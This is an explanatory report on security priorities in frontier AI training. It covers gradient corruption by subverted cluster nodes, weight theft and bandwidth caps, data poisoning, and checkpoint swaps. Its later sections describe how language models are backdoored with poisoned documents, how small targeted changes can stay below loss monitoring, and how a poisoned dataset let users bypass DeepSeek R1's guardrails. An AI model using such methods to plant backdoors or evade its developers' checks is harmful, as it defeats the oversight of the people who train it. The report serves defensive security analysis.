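# Gradient-Integrity Defenses and Other Security Priorities in Frontier AI Training

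## How a training run is divided among machines, and where gradients can be corrupted

Gradient-integrity defenses check the calculations that thousands of machines contribute to training a large AI model, or limit the damage when some of those calculations are wrong. The model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little until the model predicts its training data well. No single computer could do this work in a reasonable time. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports training speeds for a model with 2 trillion weights on 12,288 Nvidia GB300 chips, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 54-day run on 16,384 chips for Meta's Llama 3. These chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), combine their results at every step. An attacker who controls one machine in the cluster, known as a subverted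 node, could therefore influence the model even if all the other machines are sound.

The attacker could use the same machine to steal the model or to slip bad examples into its training data. A developer with a fixed security budget has to weigh these dangers against one another, and to do that it first needs to understand how the machines share the work.

### One training step

A training step begins when the software divides a batch of data among workers, each of which is a machine or group of machines that computes one share of the step. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, Hugging Face's guide to training on GPU clusters, puts recent batches at 4 to 60 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Each worker runs its part of the batch forward through the model's layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the ones it receives and passes them to the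 next layer. The model ends with a prediction, and a score called the loss measures how wrong it was. The worker then goes backward through the layers to compute the gradient, a list of numbers showing how each weight should change to lower the loss on that share of the data.

With n workers, the cluster averages their gradients:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

An optimizer, or update rule, uses this average to change the weights, and all workers start the next step from the same new values. The cluster periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's running records, so that training can resume after a crash. Wan and colleagues mention 30 minutes or 100 steps as common intervals. Their system, which runs in production at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, can save at every step with less than 0.9% overhead.

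When gradients are averaged across n workers, a worker that shifts its gradient by an amount d moves the average by d/n, and every copy of the model takes the shifted update. A large enough d can move the average anywhere. *ByzShield* (2020) credits Blanchard and colleagues (2017) with the general result that no linear method of combining gradients withstands even one faulty worker. But large shifts can be detected. ByteDance's monitoring treats a fivefold jump in the loss or in the size of the gradient as a sign of a fault, so a crude attack there would probably halt the run instead of steering the model. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed must use small shifts, which averaging then divides by n.

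### An example with sixteen machines

In the setup described so far, called data parallelism, every worker has a whole copy of the model. Large models don't fit on one GPU. Hugging Face estimates that the weights, gradients and optimizer states of a model with 70 billion weights take up about 1,120 gigabytes, and an H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers therefore split the model as well as the data.

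This section borrows a small layout that Wan and colleagues use to illustrate one of their fault-finding methods. It has 16 machines, numbered 0 to 15, with two GPUs each. Suppose the model has 32 layers and the batch contains 1,024 documents.

Machines 0 to 3 form a pipeline that divides the model by layer (pipeline parallelism). Machine 0 holds layers 1 to 8, machine 1 holds layers 9 to 16, and so on. On the forward pass, each machine sends activations to the next. On the backward pass, each machine sends gradients of the activations to the previous one, which needs them to compute the gradients for its own weights. Machines 4 to 7, 8 to 11 and 12 to 15 are three more copies of the same pipeline, and each copy processes 256 of the documents (data parallelism). Machines 0, 4, 8 and 12 all hold layers 1 to 8, so they average their weight gradients with one another. Inside each machine, the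 two GPUs split the matrices of every layer and exchange partial results several times per layer (tensor parallelism). This produces so much traffic that engineers usually keep tensor parallelism within one machine.

With fully sharded training, each of the 16 machines would instead store one sixteenth of the weights, gradients and optimizer records, and run the whole model on its own 64 documents. It would collect each layer's weights from the other machines just before using them and discard them right afterwards. The machines would then average their gradients, with each receiving the result for its own sixteenth, updating those weights and supplying them to the others. The arrangement matters for theft because every weight passes through every machine, whereas a machine in a pipeline handles only its own layers.

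Real runs mix these methods. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run with 16 pipeline stages and no tensor parallelism, on 1,024 GPUs at first and 1,536 later. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes training Trinity Large on 2,048 GPUs in fully sharded groups of 128, which makes 16 copies of the model. Both runs also used expert parallelism, in which some layers consist of many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and different GPUs hold different experts.

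The layout determines how many gradients go into each average. In the small example, 16 machines train the model, but each layer's average combines only four gradients, one of which would come from a subverted machine. In A.X K1's first configuration, 64 GPUs worked on each pipeline stage. In Trinity's configuration, one GPU contributes about 1/2,048 of the average for the layers outside the experts, and a whole machine, often with eight GPUs, contributes more. The size of a cluster is therefore a poor guide to how much averaging dilutes one bad contribution.

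### Where a subverted node could alter the result

Gradient integrity means that every gradient used in training is the one the agreed code and data would produce. A compromised node could violate it at several points in a training step.

A compromised node could corrupt its gradient by swapping some of its assigned documents for others. If it then computes the gradient correctly, checking the arithmetic will not reveal the swap, because the result is correct for the documents it used.

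An attacker could also corrupt gradients through the training code, which changes often. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts for code or data adjustments over three months, 17.3% of all the incidents they recorded. A malicious change included in an ordinary update would reach all machines at once, so the attacker would not need to compromise individual nodes. Comparing workers with one another would not reveal the change, because all of them would be wrong in the same way.

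In a pipeline, activations carry errors further than gradients do. Suppose machine 0 sends out wrong activations. Machines 1, 2 and 3 then compute correctly on bad input, so the whole pipeline's gradients are wrong. Those gradients make up a quarter of the average for all 32 layers, even though machine 0 holds only eight layers. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) adds that such an error can grow from stage to stage and cross a detector's threshold only several machines later, so the detector flags a machine that is working correctly.

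The node could also change its gradient before sending it. Much of the theory assumes a central server that collects and averages the gradients; *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) calls this the "now classical" design. Fully sharded training has no such server. The workers add the gradients themselves, and each one finishes the sum for its own slice of the model. A subverted node could therefore submit a correct gradient and still falsify the average for its slice or the updated weights it passes on. A defense that inspects incoming gradients has to run somewhere the attacker does not control.

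Checkpoints are the last place where corruption can enter a training run. ByteDance's system stores backup copies of each machine's state on other machines, so one node may hold part of what another will load after a crash. Loading happens often. Wan and colleagues describe a job on 1,000 GPUs that went through 28 separate runs in ten days. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend checksums and signatures on checkpoints to guard against an attacker who replaces all of a model's weights. A signature shows that nobody has changed the file since it was signed, but it can't show whether a bad gradient had altered the weights before then.

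### Theft, poisoning and corruption

Security engineers sort such harms by the property they damage. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. Weight theft, in which an attacker copies a model's weights out of the developer's control, violates it. Integrity means that data and systems remain authentic and uncorrupted. Gradient corruption violates integrity, and so does data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples that teach the model something its developer did not intend. An attacker might use either to create a backdoor, hidden behavior that the model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. Availability means that a system works when its owner needs it. A node violates availability if it crashes the run or sends gradients so extreme that the operators have to stop and restart the run, which delays the developer but gives the attacker no control over the model.

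Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets too little attention from companies and governments. Within integrity, they put data poisoning first, partly because an outsider can plant text on the public internet without touching the cluster. They rank direct tampering with weights lower because random noise in the weights makes the loss jump, and developers who log the loss at each checkpoint will see it. That argument works well for sabotage but is weaker for small, precisely targeted changes. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, constructed gradient changes that altered selected predictions of a model and left its overall benchmark performance nearly the same. But the attacker in their experiments ran the entire training job, with no uncorrupted machines to dilute the effect, and the job adapted an existing model instead of training a new one. The result shows that gradients can carry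 a targeted change, but not that one machine among hundreds could deliver it.

### Three families of defense, and the limits of attestation

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average of gradients with a rule that limits the effect of a few bad ones. Papers on the subject use the term "Byzantine" for workers that may send anything, through fault or malice. Recomputation repeats chosen parts of the training on trusted machines and compares the results with the recorded ones. In attestation, each machine's hardware signs a report of the firmware and software it has loaded, so that a verifier can check the report against an approved list.

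Robust aggregation works only where several workers send gradients for the same weights, so it does not cover the activations in a pipeline, as Dolatabadi and colleagues point out. Rounding complicates checks that recompute gradients, because the order in which computers add numbers changes the last digits. Two different models of GPU can therefore return slightly different gradients for identical work, so Su and colleagues accept differences up to a measured limit. A uniform cluster can allow an exact check. After some code changes, ByteDance's engineers roll the run back a few steps and check that the loss repeats bit for bit.

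Attestation looks like the most direct of the three, but its limits are the easiest to miss. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) describes a typical exchange, which begins when the verifier sends the machine a fresh challenge. A trusted hardware component gathers evidence about the machine's software and signs it together with the challenge, which stops anyone from passing off an old report as new. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the evidence with reference values. Many schemes combine this with a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's own operator. The Consortium, an industry body, defines such an environment by three assurances: outsiders cannot read its data, change its data, or change its code. The definition does not cover attacks on availability.

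A valid report of this kind covers what was on the machine at one moment. In *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference description of attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues warn that the machine's state might change immediately after it produces the evidence. If an intruder gets in later through a flaw in approved software, the earlier report remains valid. A trusted execution environment narrows this gap by protecting code while it runs, and the Consortium even says that users can then trust the results of the computation.

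That confidence depends on good inputs and working chips. Approved code will produce a wrong gradient under a correct signature if it receives poisoned documents or wrong activations from the previous machine, or if it runs on a faulty GPU. Wan and colleagues describe a case of silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces wrong results without raising an alarm. The errors appeared only with certain data types, and not every time. Finding the GPUs responsible took more than eight hours of stress testing, and a report on loaded software would not have identified them.

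Coverage is also a problem for trusted execution environments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges them better suited to limited checks on single GPUs than to attesting a full frontier training run, at least until protection across whole clusters is ready for production. For older GPUs that lack these environments, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes an attested core on an ordinary processor. Attestation shows only that this core is genuine, so the core checks the GPUs' gradients by recomputing a random sample of them.

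### The decision at issue

The throughput overhead of a defense is the share of training speed that the developer loses to it. On a cluster of 12,288 GPUs, a 1% overhead equals the output of about 123 GPUs. Over a run like Llama 3's, which lasted 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, it equals about 13 hours of the whole cluster's time, or about 212,000 GPU-hours. Engineers work to achieve gains of this order. Trinity's team, for example, upgraded its training software in the middle of the run and gained roughly 5% in throughput.

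A developer that gives up one percent of training speed to protect gradient integrity could instead spend the same money on tighter controls against copying the weights, on screening the training data, or on more training. The choice depends on what an attacker who has subverted one node could gain by corrupting gradients, beyond what they could get more easily by stealing the weights or poisoning the data, and on how much of that extra gain the defense would prevent.

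## What an attacker can steal from one subverted machine

A machine in a training cluster holds some of the model's weights, the training code, and credentials, such as access keys, that let it fetch data and checkpoints from other systems. An attacker who controls the machine can start copying all of this immediately. Corrupting a gradient helps the attacker only later, if at all, because the developer must first finish training the model and deploy it. This is the main argument for spending on theft defenses first.

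The weights are the most valuable thing on the machine. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that the weights combine everything a developer has paid for, including computing power, data and better algorithms. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND put the computing cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief also needs the architecture, meaning the model's structure before training begins, but might work it out from the weights.

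A developer cannot recover a stolen copy of a model, even if it can repair its own. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, that the thief can also strip out the safety training. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably a second, that had leaked and could not be recovered.

### How long a copy takes

Take a model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes. A copy is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the time needed to send it out is

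time = size in bits / connection speed in bits per second

At 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary office connection, the copy takes about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 185 days.

Most of the training state is gradients and optimizer records, which a thief can leave behind because they aren't needed to run the model. A thief who accepts some loss of quality can also round each weight to four bits, which shrinks the copy to a quarter of the size.

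| What leaves the cluster | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, two bytes per weight | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| Whole model, four bits per weight | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| One of 16 pipeline stages, two bytes per weight | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| A file of training code | 100 kilobytes | under a millisecond | 0.8 seconds |

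How much of the model an attacker can steal from one machine depends on how the developer has split the model across machines. In a pipeline with 16 stages and one machine per stage, each machine holds a sixteenth of the layers, or 125 gigabytes. That portion is useless alone, so the attacker needs a machine from every stage, or one whose credentials give access to the stored checkpoints. Subverting the same stage in a second copy of the pipeline doesn't help, because it holds the same layers.

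Fully sharded training exposes much more to a thief, because every layer passes through every machine at each step. One subverted node can assemble the whole model if it has room to store it. A thief with a slow connection would have to save a full copy before sending it out. The weights change at every step, so layers sent as training proceeded over several months would come from different versions of the model. Expert parallelism is a partial exception, because each machine receives only its own experts, and all the experts together usually make up most of the weights.

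### Algorithms and credentials

Training code is tiny compared with weights, and some of it is very valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A rival who learns a year's worth of these improvements gains roughly as much as it would by tripling its computing power. Thiergart notes that such a secret may be only a couple of lines of code. No practical limit on connection speed would stop an attacker from sending out so little data.

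An attacker who wants algorithms may not need a machine in the cluster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes by which algorithmic secrets can leak, including conversations, conference talks and screens that an outsider can see. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence operations, such as getting information out of employees, as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. A training machine does hold the code the developer is actually using, while an employee may remember only part of it. The weights also reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so preventing weight theft protects a few algorithms too.

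An attacker with stolen credentials can use a model without copying it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that an outside tip revealed in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which they used to run Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, but Anthropic closed it within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. Because a developer can cancel a stolen key, stealing one is less serious than stealing weights, unless the key gives access to the weights.

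Rivals can also copy part of a model's ability without a break-in, by collecting its answers and training their own model on them, a method called distillation. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens this way since at least late 2024. The advisory is good evidence of demand for copied capabilities, which is a reason to take theft seriously. But distillation can meet some of that demand, which makes a subverted node slightly less valuable to a thief.

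### How well developers protect their weights

RAND's 2024 study identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights. The team interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies, and looked for evidence that attackers had used each method against real systems. It accepted some methods on expert testimony alone, for instance when most of the experts who commented thought a new kind of attack was likely. The methods include ordinary break-ins, bribing staff and gaining physical access to hardware, so a subverted training node is only one of many ways the weights could be stolen.

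The study also defined five security levels, each based on the type of attacker it should stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 2 is meant to stop professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should hold against cybercrime syndicates and malicious insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 should withstand those agencies' top-priority operations.

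These levels concern theft. RAND deliberately excluded model integrity from the study, while acknowledging that it matters. Many level 3 measures, such as stricter access controls, would make it harder to subvert a node for any purpose, but reaching level 3 does not show that a developer could detect a bad gradient.

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving toward level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4 and some much further behind. This was a personal judgment, and Thiergart noted that the companies did not publish their levels. Anthropic uses its own standard, ASL-3, whose numbering does not match RAND's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* records that the company activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and found the standard feasible.

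A year and a half later, little had changed. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the report, which relied on two unnamed people for the ratings. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But according to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer met that standard.

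Commercial pressure helps explain the slow progress. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, observe that developers' security commitments are voluntary and inconsistent, and that competition is a reason to doubt self-regulation will be enough. The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that even a safety-minded company should not adopt level 5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would then pressure it to rush. The essay considers level 3 right for the models of the time, because it was meant to keep weights away from criminals who might publish them.

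### Weight enclaves and the bandwidth cap

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed public plan for level 5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force that includes engineers from frontier developers. They want developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their main use case is a developer close to automating AI research, whose models would be especially tempting to steal.

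The draft starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. This network contains weight enclaves, isolated groups of machines that alone have direct access to the most sensitive models. All work that needs the weights takes place in an enclave, including training, running the model and studying its internals. Researchers cannot write and run code there interactively. Each enclave must fit in a single facility.

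Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave. The limit does not depend on recognizing stolen data, so it holds even if the attacker controls machines inside and nobody notices the theft. Thiergart and colleagues add monitoring and traffic analysis, but rely on the limit in case those fail. Because the limit applies to the enclave as a whole, subverting more machines does not get the weights out any faster.

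Such a cap works only if the model is much larger than the data that has to leave for legitimate purposes. This is often true for text. At about six bytes per word, a connection of 1 megabit per second carries some 20,000 words a second. But large numbers of AI agents could need more. Ten thousand agents writing ten words a second each would need 4.8 megabits per second, and at that rate an attacker could send out our 2-terabyte model in about 39 days. To save capacity, the draft suggests removing the models' written reasoning from answers before they leave, or moving more of the work inside the enclave.

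Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a figure for the cap. For the theft of the example model to take a year, the cap would have to be about half a megabit per second, or 127 kilobits per second if the thief rounds the weights to four bits. The theft could continue after training ends, because the finished weights stay in use. Delay still reduces the thief's gain. If the computing power needed to train an equally good model keeps halving every eight months, then by the end of a 185-day theft a rival could train one with about 59% of what it would have needed at the start.

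The cap makes training across several sites much harder. A gradient contains one number for every weight, so at two bytes per number a full gradient for this model is also 2 terabytes. Sending one gradient per day requires a link of about 185 megabits per second, which a thief could use to copy the entire model in a day. The draft therefore forbids direct network links between enclaves and requires staff to use encrypted physical media to carry anything that exceeds the cap.

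Current training methods may not work under this rule. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative alternative in which sites use reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, and exchange gradients on physical media once a day. They list the problem among their open questions, along with whether encryption could make long-distance links safe enough to relax the rule.

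### Why the cap does not stop a bad gradient

Stolen weights have to leave the enclave across its capped boundary, but a corrupted gradient passes from the subverted node into the model without crossing it. The gradient travels over the connections between workers, which the developer cannot throttle without stopping training. At 1 megabit per second, sending a single full gradient for the example model would take 185 days.

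Moving gradients between sites on encrypted drives doesn't solve this problem. Encryption protects a gradient in transit, but not from a subverted node that alters it before encryption. With only four sites, one site's gradient would also make up a quarter of the average. A daily exchange would at least give the developer some hours to check each gradient before using it, which ordinary training steps do not.

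Pipelines have the same asymmetry on a smaller scale. They limit what one machine can steal, but not how many layers its wrong activations can corrupt, as the 16-machine example showed.

Besides the cap, Level 5 includes measures to protect integrity. Thiergart and colleagues name integrity as a goal alongside confidentiality, and they require screening of outside data for poisoned examples. They also want AI chips to run only signed code, keep their memory closed to the host computer, and encrypt what they send to one another. An attacker who controlled only the host would then find it hard to alter a gradient. The encryption would also expose changes made on the cables between chips, but not a wrong gradient from a chip that someone had tampered with during manufacturing, since that chip would encrypt it correctly. Current chips do not offer all the protections the draft calls for.

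An air gap also hinders theft more than corruption. A thief needs a way to get data out, whereas malicious hardware could in principle carry its instructions with it and alter gradients without ever contacting its maker. The maker would have to know a good deal about the training run in advance. Theft could supply some of that knowledge, since, as Thiergart warns, stolen algorithmic secrets allow better-informed sabotage. The cap does little to prevent the theft of those secrets, which are small enough to pass through it in seconds.

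### Whether corruption is worth the attacker's trouble

Even with an open channel, an attacker would find it hard to benefit from corrupting a gradient. The change must be too small for monitoring to catch, yet still affect the model after averaging and the rest of training. A backdoor is worthless if the developer abandons the model or never gives the attacker a chance to use the trigger. An attacker who steals the model faces none of these conditions, but does need the hardware to run it.

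The attacker must also work out which gradient would produce the desired change. The attacker in Su and colleagues' experiments ran the whole job, but an attacker who controls one node among many would have to steer a model whose weights shift at every step in response to the other nodes' data. An attacker who only wants to delay the developer can do so more easily by crashing machines.

Thiergart makes the best case for still taking covert sabotage seriously. A state that already has an equally good model gains less from stealing a rival's and more from slowing the rival down, particularly if AI systems are doing much of the research and a short delay could decide who leads. Sabotage that gradually degraded a model could waste months of computing before anyone understood the cause. Thiergart argues from incentives and cites no case of anyone sabotaging a training run this way, but those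 incentives would give some attackers a motive to corrupt gradients even if theft were easy.

For other attackers, much depends on how well the developer has blocked theft. The invented figures below illustrate this, assuming that a successful theft and a successful corruption would each cost the developer $1 billion. Treating the two as equally serious has some precedent. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) put copying weights without authorization and maliciously modifying them in the same category of critical safety incident.

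| | Before enclave and cap | After enclave and cap |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attacker subverts a node | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that theft then succeeds | 50% | 1% |
| Chance that corruption then succeeds | 1% | 1% |
| Expected loss from theft | $50 million | $0.2 million |
| Expected loss from corruption | $1 million | $0.2 million |

Before the improvements, corruption accounts for about 2% of the expected loss, and money is better spent on preventing theft. Afterwards it accounts for half, even though the expected loss from corruption has fallen by 80% because the enclave makes nodes harder to subvert. Better theft defenses therefore raise the relative importance of gradient integrity, but a gradient defense may still not be worth its price.

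The table doesn't account for attackers who change their plans. Criminals who wanted to sell the weights would probably give up and move to another target, since corrupting a gradient earns them nothing. A state that had hoped to catch up by stealing the model might instead try to hold the developer back, which would make attempted corruption more likely than before. The first column still applies to developers at or near level 3, where a thief has far better prospects than an attacker trying to corrupt gradients.

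## Poisoned data and other ways to corrupt a model

An attacker may be able to backdoor or weaken a model without tampering with gradients. Anyone can publish text that a developer might later collect as training data. An insider can edit the data for the last stages of training, alter the training code or replace a saved checkpoint. Protecting gradients is worthwhile only if falsifying them gives the attacker something these methods do not, or if the developer has already made these methods harder to use.

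### Planting text in public data

Earlier research on poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so poisoning them seemed to require more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch.

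The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights. In the main runs, the team trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

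The team measured the effect by adding the trigger to 300 test prompts and recording how much the perplexity of the model's answers rose. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the largest model's data would have had to plant 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

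An outsider could plausibly get this much text into a training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical public training dataset. Banerjee and Aarne describe a real case from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on that text, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails.

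It is less clear how useful such a backdoor would be to a serious attacker. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during training. In another experiment, on a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights, the trigger made the model switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. But they did not test more complex behavior, such as an AI agent that acts maliciously only in certain settings. Their largest model is also much smaller than the 2-trillion-weight model in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*.

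They also did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant. They consider earlier evidence on this inconclusive. In their experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of attack "spray and pray". The attacker cannot control whether the planted text gets through the developer's filters, whether the developer selects it for training, or whether it then has the intended effect.

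### Poisoning the later stages of training

Most post-training data comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs an insider to poison it. But if a developer trains on users' ratings, outsiders could coax bad answers from the model and then rate them highly. Developers also buy examples from contractors. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker might infiltrate a contractor, although there is less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to poison web data.

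Inside access makes the attack more reliable because an insider can study the developer's filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also think developers probably vet this data less strictly, because they expect attacks to come through the public internet.

Backdoors can also be more useful to an attacker. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack's success rate barely changed when they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and it scored about as well on standard benchmarks as a model trained on clean data. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples in the same way when the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

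Such examples contain the trigger in plain text, so a developer might catch them by reading the data. Banerjee and Aarne point to two newer papers on backdoors that are harder to catch this way. In *Phantom Transfer*, a language model judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked and what the backdoor did. In *Inductive Backdoors*, models learned a trigger and a malicious behavior by generalizing from training data that contained neither.

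These results weaken one of the better reasons to attack gradients instead of data, which is that a false gradient leaves no suspicious document for a filter to catch. Poisoned data may pass the filter anyway.

### What a subverted node adds

An attacker who subverts a node can replace some of the documents it receives, which poisons the data after filtering. If a developer spread the largest run by Souly and colleagues evenly over 2,048 workers, each would process about 127 million tokens. One worker could insert all 420,000 poisoned tokens by replacing about one token in 300. Checking the node's arithmetic would not reveal the replacement, so the developer would need an independent record of which documents the node should have used.

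The attacker could go further and send gradients that no honest calculation would produce, either to exaggerate the effect of the poisoned documents or to push the weights in a direction that no real document would. It could also wait until late in the run, when less clean training remains to weaken the backdoor. Planted documents stay in the dataset, where investigators can find them later, but a false gradient leaves no separate record once the cluster has added up the gradients, unless the developer stored it.

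Averaging shrinks small gradients, but an attacker who controls a node can exaggerate them only so far before they set off alarms. In the German backdoor experiment, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to go through a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data before it learns the behavior. If they are right, one large false gradient would work less well than many small ones, and the attacker would have to control the node for longer. An insider who poisons post-training data gets the benefit of late timing without controlling a node.

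### Byzantine and poisoned workers in theory

A theoretical result seems to favor the attacker who sends false gradients. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of bad worker. A poisoned worker chooses bad data before training starts and then follows the rules. A Byzantine worker can send anything, see every message between the honest workers and the server, and change its tactics at each step.

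A central server receives gradients from n workers, of which f are bad. It averages only the n − f gradients that agree most closely with one another.

Boudou and colleagues then ask how stable the training is. If someone replaces a single example in the honest workers' data, how much can the finished model's loss change on any given input? A model that depends heavily on single examples may do worse on data it has not seen, so instability is a way of measuring harm to generalization. Leaving out constant factors, the bad workers add this much instability:

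- poisoned workers: f / (n − f)
- Byzantine workers, if they make up at least a third of the total: at least √(f / (n − 2f))

With 15 workers, five of them bad, the formulas give 0.5 for poisoning and 1 for Byzantine behavior. With seven bad workers, they give about 0.9 and 2.6. The values differ because Byzantine workers can watch for a tiny change in what the honest workers send and then push the model the opposite way, whereas a poisoned worker's data is already fixed.

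In a frontier training run, a third of the workers would mean six of the 16 machines in the example layout, or almost 700 of Trinity's 2,048 GPUs, far more than an attacker with one node controls. For smaller shares, Boudou and colleagues prove only an upper limit on the harm that Byzantine workers can do. With one bad worker in 16, that limit is about four times the figure for poisoning, again leaving out constants, but nobody has proved that an attacker can reach it. In a simulation with 15 workers and a model with a single weight, Byzantine behavior did more harm than poisoning even when few workers were bad.

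The proof also assumes a convex loss, which has no separate valleys for training to get stuck in, but the loss of a language model is not convex. The paper includes some results for non-convex losses and argues that the gap does not depend on its basic assumptions. A bigger difficulty is that the proof gives half the honest workers examples that pull in the opposite direction from the other half's. A developer who shuffles one large dataset across its own cluster gives every worker much the same mixture.

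Language models also tend to see most of their training documents only once or a few times. Boudou and colleagues mention an earlier analysis by Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) that is closer to this situation, because honest workers draw fresh examples at every step. In that setting, the two kinds of attack do comparable harm on unseen data. Neither analysis covers backdoors, since a backdoored model can perform well on ordinary text.

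So the theory gives little reason to think that one Byzantine node in a developer's own cluster can do far more damage than one node with poisoned data. Boudou and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that each worker's gradient follows from data it committed to in advance. With such proofs, a Byzantine worker could do no more harm than a worker with poisoned data, but the developer would still have to deal with the bad data.

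### Tampering with weights and swapping checkpoints

In their ranking for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne place direct changes to the weights below data poisoning because crude tampering is easy to spot. Random noise makes the loss jump, and weights set to zero are visible on inspection.

That reasoning does not carry over to small changes in a well-chosen direction. If an attacker changes the weights w by a small amount d, the loss on the developer's test data becomes approximately

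L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g · d + ½ dᵀHd

where g is the gradient of that loss and H describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. Random noise spreads over all directions, including the steep ones, so the last term grows quickly. An attacker who can calculate a suitable d may be able to avoid the steep directions and keep both added terms close to zero. The same change can still have a large effect on text containing the trigger, because that text has a different loss with a different gradient.

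The developer's test data will rarely contain the trigger. If it appears in one of 100,000 test documents, and the backdoor raises the loss on that document by 5, the average loss rises by 0.00005, which nobody would notice. Fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues support this, since ordinary gradient steps produced backdoored models with nearly normal benchmark scores.

Gradient attacks may still deserve a low priority, but only because one node can hardly steer a model that the other workers keep changing. The attack would not be visible in the loss curve.

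Banerjee and Aarne are more worried about checkpoint swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned version of the model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it. This removes most of the difficulties, because the attacker can check that the backdoor works and that the loss looks normal before making the swap. If the attacker replaces the final checkpoint, no further training will gradually remove the backdoor. The attacker does need hardware, permission to write to the developer's storage and, in most cases, a stolen copy of the weights to start from, so preventing weight theft also helps protect against swaps.

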